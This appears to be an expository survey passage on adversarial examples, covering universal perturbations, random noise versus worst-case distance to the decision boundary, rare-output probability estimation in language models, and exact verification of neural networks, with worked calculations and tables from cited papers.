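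Tramèr and colleagues also derived conditions under which a mean shift is guaranteed to fool a model on some inputs. They treated the model as a feature map followed by a linear classifier. The classifier's weights must align closely enough with the difference between the class means in feature space, and the feature map must largely preserve the direction of the shift. The quadratic model met both conditions. The convolutional network did not meet the second, but the attack still fooled it on 24% of digits.

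They then built a dataset in which class averages miss the most useful information. They added coloured marks to two central pixels, with opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. If positive and negative values are equally common, each pixel has the same marginal distribution in both classes, but their product identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic model relied on the marks, while the linear model did not use them. Both remained easy to fool, but small changes that fooled one did not fool the other.

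### One change for every image

A universal perturbation is one fixed change meant to alter the predicted class of most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such changes out of many individual ones:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take an image x from a training set. If v already changes its class, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise use DeepFool to find a small extra change that takes x + v across the boundary, and add it to v.
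4. If v now exceeds the size limit, project it back to the limit.
5. Repeat over the whole set until v fools enough images.

The perturbation v was built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 50,000 others. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, and v was limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 10 or an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, each about 4% of the average for an image.

| Network | Images fooled, ℓ∞ | Images fooled, ℓ2 |
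|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

These rates are high, but the changes are much larger than the minimum. DeepFool's individual changes for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 size. The universal change was about 20 times as large and still left 18% of images with their original labels. Part of the excess comes from using one size for every image, since a change large enough for images far from the boundary is much larger than necessary for those close to it.

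In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested per-image and universal attacks on a detector of AI-generated images, using the same size limit for both. The attacks could alter only a band covering 22% of the image's height, by at most 16/255 per pixel, and had to survive resizing and compression. Separate changes for each image made the detector accept 78% of synthetic images as real, and one universal change did so for 34.5%, compared with 5.5% without an attack. The 78% figure may be unreliable, because the paper also reports 88.5% accuracy under that attack. If half the test images were synthetic, as in the full dataset, accuracy could be at most 61%.

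*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) helps explain why one change works on so many images. It analyses attacks confined to one direction or a small set of directions. For a linear classifier, let α be the length of the part of the unit normal that lies within the allowed directions. Here α replaces the cosine, so an input at distance r from the boundary needs a change of size r/α.

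For example, with 10,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and a flat boundary through the centre, an unrestricted change of size 1 can flip about 68% of inputs. If the attacker may use only 100 random directions, α is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, and flipping the same share takes a change of size 10. This is still small compared with the size of a typical input, which is about 100.

A network's gradient varies between inputs, so the best shared directions are those that line up most closely with the gradients at many of them. Dohmatob and colleagues proved a minimum success rate for this case too, provided the gradients are large enough and don't change direction too quickly.

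In a two-class problem, alignment alone isn't enough for a universal perturbation. If the boundary is flat, a fixed change that pushes images of class A towards class B also pushes images of class B further into their own region. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by reversing the shift for the other class. With a thousand classes the difficulty almost disappears, because one change can push nearly every image towards the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this pattern on GoogLeNet, although their method didn't choose those labels in advance.

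### Directions that belong to a class

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions tied to a particular class. For a class such as "frog", they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the frog boundary. They then averaged the boundary's second derivatives over those points and took the directions of strongest curvature. This extended the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that different images share directions along which the boundary is curved.

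Moving along the most positively curved direction, either forwards or backwards, raised the frog score for most images, and a large enough step made the network classify them as frogs. Moving along the most negatively curved directions made it stop classifying frog images as frogs. Moving along flat directions had almost no effect. For one network, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer changed the classification to "frog".

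The class score followed nearly the same curve along such a direction for every starting image, but the curve was shifted up or down depending on the image. A fixed step therefore adds a similar amount to the score of many images. An image that starts with a larger margin still takes a larger step to fool, and the attacker can learn that margin only by checking the image.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the parts of the images that lay along selected directions. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions preserved much of the networks' accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. The changes DeepFool made to individual images also lay mostly along the curved directions, and it needed much larger changes when confined to directions that the network hardly used for classification.

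The directions along which the networks were vulnerable also helped them classify new images correctly. Overfitting along irrelevant directions is therefore unlikely to fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks, contrary to Tanay and Griffin's suggestion.

### What a reusable change saves

An attacker may accept a larger change if it takes less work to find. Frequency-ratio word lists need no queries, and class-mean shifts need only labelled data. A universal perturbation takes many gradient computations to build, but the attacker then just adds it to each image. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) gives this saving as the main reason such attacks are a security risk.

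A universal change saves computation only if the attacker wants to alter many inputs. Each pass of the universal algorithm may run DeepFool on all 10,000 training images, so an attacker with full access to the model and only a hundred images to alter has little reason to use it. A smaller training set reduces the computation but also the success rate. With 500 training images, the universal change for GoogLeNet fooled the network on just over 30% of new images. Lowd and Meek apply the same reasoning to spam, where sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get ten million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts.

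Universal changes also work on networks that the attacker has never seen, though less well. The one built for VGG-19 fooled the five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images, and the lowest rate for any pair was 39.2%. (Changes optimised for one image carry over too once enlarged, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST.)

When an attacker reuses the same changes, the defender can train on them. Lowd and Meek's word lists reduced the amount of spam that filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After they retrained the filters on messages containing words from the same lists, the filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack. Lowd and Meek didn't test new lists built against the retrained filters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran that kind of test on VGG-F, an image classifier. After they trained it further on images with universal changes added, a newly computed universal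 change still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

### Controlling how often each class appears

An attacker may also want to control how often a model predicts each class across the whole dataset. Most attacks change these frequencies, which a defender could notice even if every input looks normal. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) designed attacks that fool the model on individual inputs while producing a chosen distribution of predicted classes.

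They describe the attack with a table of probabilities. The entry t_ij is the chance that the attacker tries to turn an input of class i into class j. If p_i is the original share of class i, the new share of class j is

Σ_i p_i t_ij.

Suppose three classes are equally common and the attacker wants the model to predict them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. These probabilities achieve it without leaving any input in its own class:

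| Original class | To class 1 | To class 2 | To class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The first column adds up to 1.5, and a third of that is 50%. Some target distributions can't be reached if every input is fooled. If the attacker wanted class 1 to appear 80% of the time, converting every input from the other two classes would supply only 67%, so 40% of the original class 1 inputs would have to keep their label. Vadillo and colleagues use linear programming to find a table that gives the desired distribution while letting as few inputs as possible keep their label.

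The table gives probabilities for choosing a target class, but the attacker still has to find the change to each input. For each one, the attacker runs a targeted attack towards every class and records which classes are reachable within the size limit. The attacker then takes the matching row, sets the probabilities of unreachable classes to zero, rescales the rest, and draws a target. An input near only one boundary may have just one possible target, regardless of the probabilities in the table.

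Vadillo and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes of spoken command, using a targeted version of DeepFool. They tried 100 randomly chosen target distributions. The simplest of their four methods used only the original class frequencies and matched the targets least well. The other three also used 6,000 recordings to measure which classes could be reached from which others. With the larger limits on perturbation size, these three kept the average error in a class's share to about 3 percentage points and the largest error below 9.

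When the goal was to reproduce the original class frequencies, all four methods still fooled the network on nearly as many recordings as the underlying attack, DeepFool, could. A defender who watched only the overall frequencies would have seen little change. The individual recordings were no harder to detect, because DeepFool still made the changes to each one.

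## The probability of error and the distance to the nearest error

A model can answer correctly on almost every input from some distribution even though most of them lie close to an error. The probability of error depends on how much of the distribution the errors cover, while an input's boundary distance depends only on the nearest point with a different label. Suppose the only errors near a 3,072-entry image fill a ball of radius 0.01, centred 0.1 away. Shrinking the radius to 0.001 divides the ball's volume by 10³⁰⁷², so random noise is far less likely to land in it, but the distance to the nearest error only increases from 0.09 to 0.099.

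### Random noise and a flat boundary

Errors can be hard to hit at random even when they fill half of the space. Put an input with 3,072 entries at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a flat boundary, ignore the limits on valid pixels, and add random noise of length 5, ten times the minimal perturbation. Only the noise's component along the boundary's normal brings the input closer to the boundary. In n dimensions, a random vector of length L has a component along any fixed direction that is roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation L/√n. Here that is 5/√3,072, or about 0.09. Crossing the boundary takes a component of 0.5, which is 5.54 standard deviations, so the probability is

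1 − Φ(5.54) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. About one noise sample in 67 million crosses. An attacker who knows the normal needs a change only just longer than 0.5.

| Length of noise | Multiple of the minimal change | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000015% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.28% |
| 20 | 40 | 8.3% |
| 27.7 | 55 | 16% |
| 50 | 100 | 29% |

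The number of dimensions makes the difference. In two dimensions, noise of length 5 would cross the same boundary 47% of the time.

### The square-root rule

How far must one go in a random direction to reach the boundary? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a simple rule. Take a random direction of length 1. The squares of its components along n perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/n. The component along the boundary's normal is therefore typically about 1/√n, and reaching a flat boundary at distance r takes a change of length

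r√n.

In the example, this length is 0.5 × 55.4 = 27.7. The length needed varies widely between directions, and in half of them the attacker must move more than about 1.5 times this length, even with the choice of going forwards or backwards.

If the attacker can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, m of the n squared components contribute, and the length needed to reach the boundary falls to r√(n/m). With 31 random directions, about 1% of the total, that length is about 5. Completely random noise of the same length crosses the boundary only once in 67 million tries.

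For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result on the condition that

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/n).

Here 1/κ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side at its most curved point. The constant ζ is close to 1 for large m and much larger for m = 1. The condition has to hold for every other class whose boundary is near enough to affect the required length. If it does and m is large, that length is very likely to be between about 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(n/m).

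The factor m/n comes from how far the search moves sideways. A change of length r√(n/m) is almost parallel to the boundary, which bends by about κs²/2 over a sideways distance s. For this change the bend is about κr²n/(2m), and the condition keeps it below a tenth of r. The condition is strict, since with r = 0.5 and m = 31 it requires a radius of curvature of at least 250, several times the diagonal of the cube of valid CIFAR-10 images.

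The rule nevertheless fitted real networks well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 1,000 images each. With subspaces of 1% of the dimensions, the average change was 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted size. They inferred that κ was small from this fit and from two-dimensional plots of the boundary, but did not estimate it. They found the restricted and unrestricted changes with a method similar to DeepFool, which often overshoots the minimum, so errors in the two sizes may partly cancel. These measurements included no subspaces smaller than 1%, so the averages do not test the rule for a single random direction.

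### Random and adversarial changes on trained networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes image by image. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in three small-image datasets and used two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each correctly classified image, they computed the loss gradient once and looked for the shortest step along it that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that step's length.

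In the table, the random columns give the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 changes succeeded. For the small-image datasets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Gradient step succeeds | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
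| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | | | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | | | 1.4% |

Random changes mostly failed at five times the length of the gradient step, but at ten times they succeeded far more often than the flat-boundary calculation predicts. For a CIFAR-10 image, the calculation gives each sample a 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ probability of success, or a 0.003% chance over 2,000 samples. The observed rate was 40.6%.

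One likely reason is that a single gradient step overestimates the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 63% of the measured one, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate at ten times the length. The same correction would still predict almost no successes at five times the length, so either the overestimate varies between images or the boundary curves towards some of them.

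Sutton and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a flat boundary at distance ε and noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The chance of crossing is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For the worked example, this limit is about 10⁻⁷, roughly seven times the Gaussian estimate. The limit shrinks exponentially as n grows, and they conclude that defences based on random sampling need exponentially many samples. That follows only if the length of the noise stays a fixed multiple of ε. Noise whose length grows with √n does not have this problem, as the 16% row in the first table shows.

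The distance must also not shrink as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues constructed a counterexample from two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the decision boundary. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a half-ball lie within about 1/√n of its flat face. The square-root rule then gives a noise length of about (1/√n) × √n = 1 in every dimension, so noise of a fixed size keeps a constant chance of changing the label.

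Stability can be defined in two ways. A classifier is ε-stable at an input if no change of size up to ε alters the label. It is ε-stable with confidence υ if a random change of that size leaves the label unchanged with probability at least υ. In the worked example, the classifier is 5-stable with a confidence of 99.999998%, but it isn't even 0.51-stable under the first definition.

On CIFAR-10, adding large amounts of random noise to the training images barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack and made them much less accurate.

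### Measuring how close an attack is to random noise

Safety evaluations often use adversarial attacks as a stand-in for ordinary disturbances. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) tested when this is reasonable. On ResNet-50 networks, up to 700,000 random changes per image produced far fewer errors than attacks of the same size, except when the changes were large.

To study the cases in between, Rossolini takes an attack's direction v, with ℓ2 length 1, and draws random vectors

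ξ = κv + z,

where each entry of z is standard Gaussian noise. (This κ is unrelated to curvature.) Each vector is then rescaled to the size of the attack. The directional perturbation risk is the share of these rescaled vectors that cause an error. At κ = 0 they are pure noise, and as κ grows they approach the attack itself. Rossolini proposes κ = n^(1/4) as a reference point that still resembles noise, which is about 7 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

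These are the averages for an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ changes of 8/255:

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at the reference point | κ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Fast gradient sign with momentum | 100% | 11.8% | 37 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |

Rossolini's directional noisy attack averages gradients over noisy versions of the current perturbation, which steers it towards broad regions of error. PGD fools the network on every image, but most of its perturbations stop working when mixed with noise. The fast gradient sign method is a much weaker attack, but it finds directions that tolerate more noise than PGD's.

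Rossolini argues that attacks that still succeed at low κ are informative about random disturbances. An image's risk at κ = 2 correlated strongly with its risk under pure noise, but the correlation was weaker at κ = 10. At κ = 5, the model had low confidence on most of the high-risk images. Confidence may therefore help identify images that random noise could affect, although it is a poor guide to boundary distance.

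However, the reference point is far from pure noise. In the flat-boundary example, with v along the normal and all changes of length 5, about 97% of samples cross the boundary at κ = 7.4, whereas pure noise crosses it with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. A high risk at the reference point can help rank inputs, but it isn't an estimate of how often noise will cause an error.

The measured risk also tends to be low for minimal perturbations. If a change only just reaches a flat boundary, almost no other change of the same length will reach it, however large the region of error behind it. A low risk may therefore mean either that the region is narrow or that the attack stopped as soon as it reached the boundary.

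### When rare errors must be close

For some distributions, geometry forces even rare errors to lie close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a random point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

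An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error it found was 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It classifies both spheres perfectly if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, but the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of the bad coefficients average out. An attacker can cause an error by shifting the point's length onto the coordinates with bad coefficients. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients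 were within the range and there were no adversarial examples on the spheres.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any model. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the model misclassifies. Among all regions of that size, the one furthest from the rest of the sphere on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Suppose the cut is at height a/√n. One coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so the cap covers a share 1 − Φ(a). Most points have a height near zero, so their distance from the cap is about a/√n. Hence, up to a constant factor,

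average distance to an error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

In 500 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10. Lowering the error rate to one in ten million raises this limit only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the average distance was close to the limit wherever they could measure the error rate.

The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, that the error rate is not zero and that distance means ℓ2. Real images differ in the first respect. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed two artificial error regions, each on one side of a flat surface:

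| Direction of the cut | Share of images in the region | Average distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Images vary a lot | 1% | about 6.5 |
| Images hardly vary | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The region that is a hundred times rarer is also nearly 80 times closer. For comparison, an ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3, so MNIST's geometry would allow a much larger distance at about the same error rate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

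### Counting the inputs near the boundary

A probability can also summarise distances. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) use the term boundary susceptibility probability, B_r, for the probability that a randomly drawn input has a boundary distance of at most r, the perturbation budget. Only the input is random, and the change to it is still the worst one within the budget.

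They relate B_r to the error rate under attack. Let E₀ be the model's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, both without an attack. Let E_r be the model's error rate under attacks of size up to r, minus the same benchmark. Then

½(E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r.

Suppose the best classifier makes no errors, the model misclassifies 3% of inputs, and 20% of inputs lie within r of the boundary. The error rate under attack is 20% if all the misclassified inputs lie within r of the boundary, and 23% if none do. The general lower limit is 11.5% because it must also hold when labels are noisy. If labels near the boundary are nearly coin flips, about half of the inputs within r of it count as errors before any attack.

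Zhang and colleagues then work out how much of this cost is unavoidable. In regions where the true class switches back and forth over short distances, a classifier faces a choice. It can ignore the switches and be wrong there, or follow them and leave many inputs close to a boundary. The cost depends on β, the smoothness of the true class probability in its least smooth direction, and on α, which is larger when fewer inputs have a class probability near one half. In the worst case, if αβ is below 1, the unavoidable cost grows in proportion to

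r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75, so making the perturbation budget r ten times smaller reduces the added error only by a factor of 5.6. If αβ is above 1, the added error is proportional to r. More training data does not remove this error. The theory assumes that inputs are spread over the whole cube with a density that never gets close to zero, which is far from true of images.

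The same kind of count works for text if we can define a distance between texts. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies paraphrases that fool classifiers of financial sentiment. A second language model converts each text into a vector, and the distance between two vectors measures how much the meaning has changed. The attacker may change the meaning by at most η.

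A text's adjusted margin is the classifier's margin on that text divided by the fastest rate at which a paraphrase can move the classifier's score per unit of change in meaning. It is the linear estimate of boundary distance, with distance measured in meaning instead of pixel values. Population attackability at budget η is the share of texts whose adjusted margin is below η.

For a fixed classifier, a random sample of texts is enough to estimate this share. With 95% confidence, a standard inequality puts the estimate from 1,000 texts within about 4.3 percentage points of the true value at all budgets at once. This bound covers sampling error but not error from the adjusted margin, which relies on a linear approximation and treats paraphrases as continuous, even though a real attacker needs an actual sentence that crosses the boundary.

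### When the probability itself is the goal

Someone who runs a model a billion times on inputs that no attacker has chosen may care more about how often it fails than about distances. At 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per use, they should expect about 15 failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate such numbers when random sampling would almost never produce a failure. For a distribution D of prompts and a particular output token t, the quantity they want is

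Pr[the model's top next token is t], with the prompt drawn from D.

This is the marginal probability of an output t, averaged over prompts. It doesn't measure how many words of a given prompt an attacker would have to change to get t.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random tokens, such as Python code fragments. They ran each model on 2³² prompts, about four billion, to find the true probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ runs, about 65,000.

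Their most accurate methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely and then corrects for the difference. If a triggering prompt has probability 10⁻⁶ under D and 0.1 under the new distribution, each hit is given a weight of 10⁻⁵. About 10% of draws are hits, so the average over all draws is about 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. The methods use gradients to find prompts that favour the output, much as an attack does.

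Another of their methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses a minimal change directly. It works with the model's last internal vector before the logits, transformed so that its entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It finds the shortest such vector that makes the model output t, then splits each sampled vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. It recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

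In this rescaled space, the probability can be calculated from the distance, and vice versa. If the vectors were Gaussian and the boundary of the region that produces t were flat, the probability would be 1 − Φ(distance), the same formula as for noise at a flat boundary. A distance of 5.54 would give 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Real activations are not Gaussian, however. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the assumption of independence mostly makes the method overestimate rare probabilities.

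Estimating a probability can also be easier than finding an example. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion article to Wu and Hilton's work there, considers a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling would return zero because it needs to find at least one such input to give a positive estimate.

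Parulekar and Liu developed a method to avoid estimates of zero, which are common for the rarest tokens. It samples internal vectors and splits the rare event into a series of more likely steps. At each step, it keeps the vectors with the highest scores for the target token, records the share it kept, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the kept vectors. Multiplying the shares gives the estimated probability. If each of 26 steps kept half the vectors, the estimate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

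The best estimator depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a check for catastrophic failures, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

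## Checking how close the result is to the true minimum

An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.5 proves that the boundary distance is at most 0.5. Finding out how much smaller the distance could be requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no change up to some size alters the class. Programs called verifiers produce such proofs. If a verifier rules out every change up to 0.45, the change found by the attack is at most about 11% larger than the minimum. Useful lower bounds are hard to get for large networks, so the main check there is to attack the same input in other ways.

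### How a verifier works

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and a logit margin F = 2 − h₁ − h₂. At the origin F is 2. How large an ℓ∞ change does it take to bring F to zero?

The fastest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges of values through the network. If each input can move by ε, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both stay between −2ε and 2ε. Neither hidden unit can exceed 2ε, so F is at least 2 − 4ε, which is positive for any ε below 0.5. The boundary distance is therefore at least 0.5. This bound is loose because no single input can bring both hidden units to 2ε: h₁ reaches it only when x₂ = ε, and h₂ only when x₂ = −ε.

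An exact method goes through the cases. Each unit is either on (its output is positive) or off, and within each of the four combinations F is linear:

- Both on: F = 2 − 2x₁, which reaches zero at x₁ = 1.
- Only the first on: F = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which reaches zero at (1, 1).
- Only the second on: the mirror image, at (1, −1).
- Both off: F = 2, so there is no boundary.

The true distance is 1, twice the interval bound.

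Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do this for whole networks. For a unit with input s between l and u and output h, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, these conditions force h to be 0, and if a = 1, they force h to equal s. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the input that satisfies these conditions and changes the class. To avoid trying every combination, it can let a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem whose solution is a lower bound. In the example this bound is 2/3, which is better than the interval bound but still below 1. The solver then fixes the variables one at a time and drops any branch whose lower bound is larger than the smallest change it has already found.

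A unit whose range lies entirely above or below zero needs no such variable, because it is always on or always off. Tjeng and colleagues compute cheap interval ranges first and use a slower, tighter method only for units that remain undecided. The number of undecided units matters far more than the size of the network, as their MNIST results at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 show:

| Network | Units | Undecided units (average) | Time per image |
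|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest. The verifier could rule out several wrong classes in advance on the other three networks, but none on this one.

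### What attacks miss

Exact verification can show how often an attack misses an adversarial example that exists. Tjeng and colleagues trained the same small convolutional architecture on MNIST for four different ℓ∞ budgets. For every test image, they either found an adversarial example within the budget or proved that none exists. They then compared these results with PGD's. The last column below, calculated from their error rates, is the share of correctly classified but vulnerable images on which PGD succeeded.

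| Budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

PGD was most likely to fail to find an adversarial example when the smallest successful change was close to the budget. An evaluator who relied on PGD at a budget of 0.4 would have called the model 61% robust when the true figure was 51%.

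Fast lower bounds can underestimate the minimum distance by as much as attacks overestimate it. On small MNIST networks, the best lower bound from the fast methods was less than half the exact ℓ∞ distance. So even when an attack has found the true minimum, its distance can be more than twice the lower bound from a fast verifier.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger the changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack were than the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a verifier that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. For each input, they started with the size of the attack's change as the upper limit and zero as the lower limit, then repeatedly ran Reluplex at a distance between the two. If it found an adversarial example, they lowered the upper limit, and if it proved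 there was none, they raised the lower limit. They stopped when the limits were within 0.001 of each other.

The experiment used ten MNIST images, with nine target classes each, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units and an adversarially trained version of it. Many runs reached the time limit, so the averages below cover only the runs that finished.

| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack | Exact minimum | Average gap |
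|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six runs are too few to say much about ℓ1 on the ordinary network. In ℓ∞ the attack did well on average, but in many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation it found.

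If the attack did poorly on an image for one target, it often did poorly for the other targets too. For a picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact minima were 21% to 47% better than the ones the attack found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the minimum for most targets. A small initial step towards the exact minimum was enough to correct this, but random initial steps didn't help much, so random restarts alone are a poor check on a result.

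Adversarial training raised the average distance to the boundary from 0.039 to 0.165 on the 35 cases that finished for both networks. Because these distances are exact minima, no future attack can overturn that result for these inputs. In seven of these cases, though, the boundary was closer after adversarial training.

### How large a network can be

In 2017, the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images. But that network misclassified 73% of images without any attack, so the result is better evidence of what the solver can handle than of whether useful classifiers can be verified. In the same year, Carlini and colleagues used an older method and put the limit on verifiable network size at a few hundred units.

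Verifiers have improved since then, and a yearly competition tracks them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams working on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the next round, which compared tools for scalability and speed on standard hardware. A single maximum network size would be a poor guide to what these tools can verify because, as the timings above show, a 500-unit network can be harder than one with 48,064 units, and a larger perturbation budget leaves more units undecided. The practical test is to run a current verifier on the model and input in question.

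### Bounding the error near the boundary

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to prove how close an attack gets to the true minimum. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a simple ℓ2 attack. It computes the gradient at the original input and follows it in a straight line to the boundary. With several classes, it does this for each rival class and keeps the shortest result.

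Call the length of this line t and the true distance d. Since the line ends on the boundary, d is at most t. Brau and colleagues proved that for a smooth boundary, and for any ρ between √2 and 2, there is a radius σ such that

t/ρ < d ≤ t

for every input closer to the boundary than σ. Within that radius, the gradient at the input points in roughly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary around that point is nearly flat. The line therefore cannot miss the boundary or travel much too far before meeting it.

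In the earlier ellipse example, the line from (2, 1) along the gradient reaches the boundary at t = 0.571, and the true distance is 0.558. With ρ = 1.461, the value Brau and colleagues favour, a t of 0.571 would place the distance between 0.571/1.461 = 0.391 and 0.571 for an input inside the guaranteed radius. The upper end is nearly exact in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

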